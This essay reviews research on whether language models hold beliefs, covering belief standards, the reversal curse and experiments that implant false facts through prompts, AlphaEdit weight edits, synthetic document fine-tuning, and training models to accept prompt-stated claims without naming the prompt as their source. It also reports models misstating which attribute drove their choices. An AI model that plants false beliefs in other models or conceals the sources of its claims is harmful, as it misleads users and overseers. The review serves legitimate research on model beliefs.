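Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think behaviour alone is too weak a guide to belief, partly because researchers can inspect a model's internal activity much more closely than a person's. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and uses the tag to determine the model's output. They suggest reading the tag with a probe.

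An entry that links Daphne Barrington to her film doesn't mark any sentence as true, so it isn't a tag of this kind. But a model could use the entry to work out a tag when it reads a sentence about her. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a representation, which can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** Most of the tags that researchers read on well-established claims should be correct. This requirement applies to the representation as a whole, so individual beliefs can be false. It can't apply directly to Daphne Barrington, because she doesn't exist. For models trained on synthetic data, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that it may make more sense to ask whether a belief is reasonable given the training. It would arguably be reasonable for a model trained on thirty wordings of the sentence, and nothing that contradicts it, to tag it as true.

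A probe's accuracy alone can mislead researchers. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to identify true sentences, but none of the sentences they used contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

**Coherence.** The tag should obey logic and probability, and it should stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe just as strongly that the dog is to the left of the cup. The two sentences about the film's director should therefore receive the same tag.

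A model could meet this requirement despite the reversal curse. Both sentences contain her name, so the model can check either one with a forward lookup. The multiple-choice scores that Lin and colleagues report suggest that a model can judge both versions consistently while failing to produce the name, although these scores aren't readings of an internal tag.

**Uniformity** requires one decoding method to work for every subject. A probe that can read whether the model thinks Paris is in France should also work on facts about Daphne Barrington. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences changed between positive and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein report as weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this standard as partly practical, because a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would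 have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to read them.

The model must use the tag as a believer uses a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Pushing the representation of the stored fact about Daphne Barrington toward falsehood should likewise affect both what the model writes about her career and its answer to a direct question.

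This standard comes closest to inferential integration, but Herrmann and Levinstein don't specify how many tasks a belief must influence. They note that researchers lack comprehensive tests of use because nobody yet understands well enough how a model combines information to produce an output. Their standards could therefore count the stored fact as somewhat belief-like even if it affects only forward answers. The original argument would need a further premise about how widely a belief must be used.

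### Whether models are under a duty to be coherent

Both the argument and the coherence standard assume that something has gone wrong when a model accepts a fact in one form but not in another. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether this assumption is right. The paper distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail to meet a norm that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

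In their view, whether a stored fact counts as a belief depends on what the model's internal states are supposed to do. A false belief is defective, but imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant isn't defective just because you aren't. A pretrained model's internal states are supposed to predict text. A false representation that helps them do this isn't defective, so it isn't held to the standard of truth and isn't a belief. The training text is also full of contradictions, so predicting it doesn't require the model to be consistent.

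Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, or train the model on text chosen for being true, the model's internal states may acquire the function of representing the world correctly. Those states can then be beliefs, and norms of coherence apply to them.

The norms also apply to degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues measure these by asking the model whether a claim p is the case:

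cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Here as(p) is the total probability of answers such as "yes" and ds(p) is the total probability of answers such as "no". Suppose that a model asked whether Daphne Barrington directed the film gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2. Its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Asked whether the film was directed by her, it gives each answer 0.3, for a credence of 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

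An argument from James Joyce shows what is wrong with this if the model aims at truth. The Brier score adds up the squared distance between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. The two sentences must be true or false together. If the model replaced both credences with their average, 0.625, its scores would be:

| | Credences of 0.75 and 0.5 | Credences of 0.625 and 0.625 |
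|---|---|---|
| If she directed it | 0.3125 | 0.28125 |
| If she didn't | 0.8125 | 0.78125 |

The consistent credences are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. If a model's goal is accuracy, this is a reason for it to give both sentences the same credence, even if it can't identify the film's director.

This changes how to judge the reversal experiments. A model trained only to predict text, and then fine-tuned on facts about made-up celebrities, isn't irrational when it fails to reverse one of those facts, because the norm doesn't apply to it. The norm does apply to a chat model trained for truthfulness, however it acquired the fact. Hofweber and colleagues regard fine-tuning and editing as changes imposed from outside, so the change is neither rational nor irrational, but the resulting state ought to be coherent.

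Even then, a model that fails to name a film's director doesn't contradict itself, any more than a person who can't remember the name does. The model that named Cora Bellingham comes closer to contradicting itself, as long as it also takes the film to have a single director. The norms also don't explain the gap, since it appears both in models they would apply to and in models they wouldn't.

### Weights or running model

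A model's weights produce answers and inferences only when a computer runs the model on some text. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish two ways a model's beliefs can change. Training can alter the weights, or a prompt can supply new information, which an ordinary transformer loses when the conversation ends. The first suggests that the believer is the trained model, which persists across conversations, and the second suggests that it is the model together with its current context.

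If the believer is the trained model, a sentence in the prompt is more like a page someone is reading than one of the model's beliefs. The gap between facts in weights and facts in context is then like the gap between what a person can do from memory and what they can do with the page in front of them. Few people would be surprised if the page made reasoning easier.

If the believer is the running model with its context, a fact in the context more plausibly counts as inferentially integrated than a fact in the weights. A fact in the weights would be more like a memory that the right question brings back. Writing out the steps of a two-hop answer would be a way of recalling such a fact, and the model's success at this would count in favour of belief. The argument from isolation would then apply to stored facts that no question has yet retrieved, and would leave open whether retrieved ones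 are beliefs.

Integration isn't enough for belief on this view either. If a prompt begins with "Suppose that Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'", the model may answer every question about the film correctly without treating the sentence as true. People reason from suppositions and stories in the same way. Hofweber and colleagues' contrast between believing and imagining applies here, because a supposition isn't defective for being false. So a model can easily use a fact in the prompt without believing it. A fact in the weights may shape what the model asserts in every conversation, yet the model may still fail to recall it when someone asks who directed the film.

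## Experiments on how belief-like stored and prompted facts are

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared false facts given to a model through a prompt, an edit to its weights, or further training, to test whether they worked like the rest of the model's knowledge. If they did, the model should apply them without a reminder and stand by them under questioning, whereas a model that is only going along with a claim should drop it when asked what it really takes to be true.

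### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. One of their false facts is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test its generality, they gave the model three kinds of task:

- a practical job where the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven
- a question about a consequence of the fact, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs
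- a rough estimate that depends on the fact through several steps, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

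For the last measure, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's internal activations for ordinary true and false statements, then checked whether the probes classified the implanted fact as true.

None of these measures tests reversal. A question about what bakers cook at 450°F would come close, but a correct answer would be little evidence about the reversal curse, because the training text can mention the temperature before or after the cakes. The generality tests also let the model write out its reasoning, unlike the two-hop questions that models fail.

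### Prompts, edits and documents compared

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They grouped the facts by how strongly each one conflicts with what the model already knows:

| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
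| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They then used three methods to convey the fact. For prompting, a language model wrote twenty persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same kind as ROME.

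The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. For each fact, the researchers generated 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens), such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

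Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the facts in tasks only distantly related to them. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest.

When challenged, the prompted model often abandoned the fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince its opponent by citing details from the invented description. The egregious facts were the main exception. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

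Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, on six of the facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their four ways of extending the reasoning consistently weakened the false belief, and the model changed its position partway through at most about 10% of the time. They point out that current training may not teach models to question what they take to be true.

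With both prompting and document training, the ordinary truth probes usually classified the false version of a fact as true and the correct version as false, except for the most egregious facts. For a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 true facts that they hadn't implanted, then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the false facts. Document training had implanted all the ones they missed, including every event after the training data ended and three of the five events before it.

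A probe can tell an implanted fact from a genuine one even when the model does not disbelieve the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on features linked to how normal a text is, and the documents they generated used words of surprise more often than web pages do. If a probe cannot tell implanted facts from genuine ones, that is evidence only against a linear difference between them.

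### Training a model to accept whatever its prompt states

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make prompted facts as deeply held as trained ones. They trained a single model on documents about many false claims. Each document followed a system prompt that stated its claim inside a facts tag, and the model was trained to predict only the document. At test time, the tag held a claim that the model had never trained on. The model therefore got the new claim from the context, but its way of treating whatever the tag contained was stored in its weights.

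A model could pass many tests by obeying the tag, so Sutradhar and Roger count an answer toward the belief rate only if it acts on the claim and never names the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions about new claims, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose with the number of claims in training:

| Training | Belief rate on new claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| 100 claims | 0.65 |
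| 10,000 claims | 0.86 |

The main figures may include some answers that cite the prompt, since an appendix gives lower rates for answers that don't, about 0.54 with 100 claims and 0.76 with 4,000. The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate for answers that don't cite the prompt rose from about 0.16 to 0.6 over the same range.

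The number of different claims seems to matter more than the number of documents about each. In a smaller experiment with 40 claims, one document per claim raised the rate from 0.08 to 0.21, 100 documents raised it to 0.28, and 500 to only 0.32. We would expect this if the model is learning a general habit instead of the individual claims.

On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained separately on documents about each claim, but it did worse when challenged. In one test, the user first asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The untrained model still asserted the claim at the end of 0.6% of these conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. Models trained separately on each claim did so more often still.

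The method also fell short on claims about events after the training data ended, which document training had implanted most convincingly. Sutradhar and Roger think the model attributes these claims to its prompt because it knows nothing about the events. An invented fact about Daphne Barrington would probably cause the same problem. Model size may be another obstacle. After training on 1,000 or more claims, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters acted on about 90% of them, but it did so without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time.

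### Reading falsity inside the model

To see whether the model privately registered a claim as false, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens. This method translates a vector from a middle layer into the tokens that it would tend to make the model produce. They counted how many of the top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Immediately after the model had read the tag, the average counts were these:

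| Model | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about this claim | 0.006 | |
| Trained on documents about another claim | 0.324 | |
| Trained to accept the tag | 0.013 | 0.010 |

By this measure, the model trained on the tag treated a false claim much like a true one. Fitting the lens to each trained model instead of the untrained model gave the same overall result.

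A low count may still mean less than it seems to. The training also lowered the count for false statements in an ordinary system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it weakened the signal even where the model wasn't supposed to accept what it read. At this point, the count also didn't predict which of 80 claims the model would defend (correlation 0.03). After a further stage of training, the correlation was −0.37, so the model defended claims with a higher count less often.

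In that further stage, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the claim without mentioning the tag. The share of conversations in which the model held firm rose from 47% to 55%, and the model cited the prompt less often. They warn that this makes the belief rate harder to trust, because they had trained the model on nearly the same thing they were measuring. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without any change in how strongly it believed the claim.

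One of their early failed runs shows how this can happen. The model's belief rate reached 1.0 after its written reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing, which left it little opportunity to mention where a claim came from.

### Predicting decisions from stated beliefs

A claim that a model keeps making when challenged may still have little influence on what the model does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. The study used nine models, from Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three subjects. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the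 higher result.

For every case, the researchers asked for three judgments of probability and thirteen decisions. Some decisions were bets. If a bet wins r points when the event happens and loses one point otherwise, a model with degree of belief z should accept when

rz > 1 − z, or z > 1 / (r + 1).

With r = 2, it should accept when the probability is above one third. Other prompts gave the same threshold directly or in terms of how bad one kind of error was relative to another.

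Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number z for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They assumed that the probability of choosing an action depends on z through

logit P(action) = α + β logit(z),

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)), and α and β are fixed for each kind of question. With β above zero, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely, so z can't encode an arbitrary set of answers.

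For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They remained accurate for subjects and ways of posing the decision that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. The answer to one direct question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions shifted when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet.

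The result supports describing capable models as having degrees of belief, at least in the interpretationist sense. It doesn't favour either weights or context as the location of beliefs, because the model had to combine the case described in each prompt with what it already knew. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, differences in their written reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities they then gave.

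Models are less reliable at explaining their choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options described by four attributes. A drug, for example, could be low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking it. Neither option was better on every attribute. After each choice, the model had to name the attribute that had mattered most.

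Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. The sum of these contributions predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The model named the attribute with the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time.

Some of these mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. Disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. But in 314 cases where the estimated and named attributes differed, removing the estimated attribute from the problem reversed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named one.

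The two studies are compatible, because a model can report how likely something is without being able to report what influenced it. Freedman and Toni claim only that their models have a weak, local form of belief. Their results are also a reason for caution about the tag experiments, where the belief rate depends partly on whether a model names the prompt as its source, because a model's failure to name a source is poor evidence that the source had no influence.

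### The evidence behind an answer

Two models can give the same answer and differ in how easily new evidence changes it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the answer the content of a belief and the resistance to new evidence its weight. They study both with coin tosses, where probability theory gives an exact standard. Someone who starts with no view about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next head a probability of

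(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5. One more head raises the first estimate to 3/5, or 0.6, but the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues gave a model some evidence about a coin, added m new tosses and fitted

p = c + aπ + Sκ,

where p is the model's new estimate, π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ the proportion in the new. The weight is w = ma/S, the number of new tosses that the old belief is worth. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64.

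The experiment used nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The prompt gave the evidence either as a list of tosses or as a summary of the counts, which should count equally. Depending on the model, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarized. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 in both forms.

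Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer without the evidence for it, and reread the text to recover how strong that evidence is. To test a belief that no text supported, they added a vector to the model's internal activity that pushed its answer toward the one a different list of tosses would have produced. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses undid the change, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not.

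Slocum and colleagues found that facts trained into the weights with documents held up better when challenged than beliefs added with a vector, though neither has any text behind it. But their documents had also taught the model supporting details, which it could recall and write down when challenged, and adding a vector doesn't supply these. Li and colleagues didn't train any beliefs into the weights, so the "weight" of a trained fact, in their sense of the word, is still unmeasured.

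### Flexibility and robustness

Facts given in context are more flexible, while facts learned by training on documents can be more robust. The table below combines these results with the earlier ones on reversal and two-hop questions. A dash means the experiments described here don't cover that combination.

| Test | In the prompt | In the weights, from short statements | In the weights, from thousands of documents |
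|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a fact stated in one order | Nearly always succeeds | Nearly always fails | – |
| Combining two new facts without written steps | Sometimes succeeds | Fails if training kept them apart | – |
| Using a false fact in distant tasks | Usually succeeds | – | Usually succeeds |
| Keeping a false fact under challenge | Often fails | – | Usually succeeds, except for egregious facts |

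The gaps in the table make it hard to tell whether storage in the weights itself makes a fact robust. Berglund and colleagues trained on thirty paraphrases of each statement in a given order, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact and found that false beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000, with less plausible facts needing more. A model trained on thirty sentences about a fact could store it in its weights and still be easy to argue out of it.

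AlphaEdit also shows that storing a fact in the weights isn't enough to make it belief-like. It changed the weights but produced neither broad use nor resistance, and writing each claim in many different forms didn't consistently help. These results don't cleanly test the effect of quantity, though, because the method is designed for short subject-object links and works poorly on a detailed story.

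A model uses a fact more widely when its training documents are more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Greater variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved performance on tasks only distantly related to the fact. The experiment doesn't show that variety makes a model more likely to maintain the fact when challenged.

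The number of different documents needed also depends on the fact. With the total amount of training held constant, repeating a much smaller set of documents did not weaken belief in the more plausible facts. For one egregious fact, however, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered belief on open questions from 80% to 50%. Repetition may therefore be enough when little in the model's earlier knowledge contradicts the claim.

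Even a large amount of training text doesn't always produce belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that certain false facts were true, and the belief disappeared when they removed the instruction. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged. When they instead trained it on documents that each began with a notice saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the model still came to believe all but the egregious facts.

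The tag experiments are the best evidence that a fact doesn't have to be in the weights to be robust. The claim was a single sentence in the prompt, yet training on other claims raised the share of conversations in which the model resisted from almost none to about half. This training changed how the model treated text in that position. Training on documents about the claim itself still worked better, perhaps because it also supplied arguments and weakened the model's memory of the correct fact.

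A prompted model that gives up a false fact can usually still recall the true one from its weights, so its lack of resistance is partly a sign that its older knowledge is intact. As a wider side effect, document training makes models more likely to treat invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things with invented names, such as the mineral "orrenite", were real. The untrained model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, compared with 0.343 for models trained on documents about one false claim and 0.116 for the model trained on the tag. All of them still gave "real" a high probability for things that exist.

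The model has no earlier fact about Daphne Barrington to revert to, so challenging its answer would test only how consistently it keeps the fact it was given. Researchers could train one model on thirty sentences about her and a second on 40,000 varied documents, always putting her name before the film's title, and give a third model a sentence stating the fact in its prompt. If larger and more varied training data makes a fact more robust to challenge but doesn't enable recall in the reverse direction, the second model should keep its answer most often when challenged but still fail to name her when asked who directed the film.
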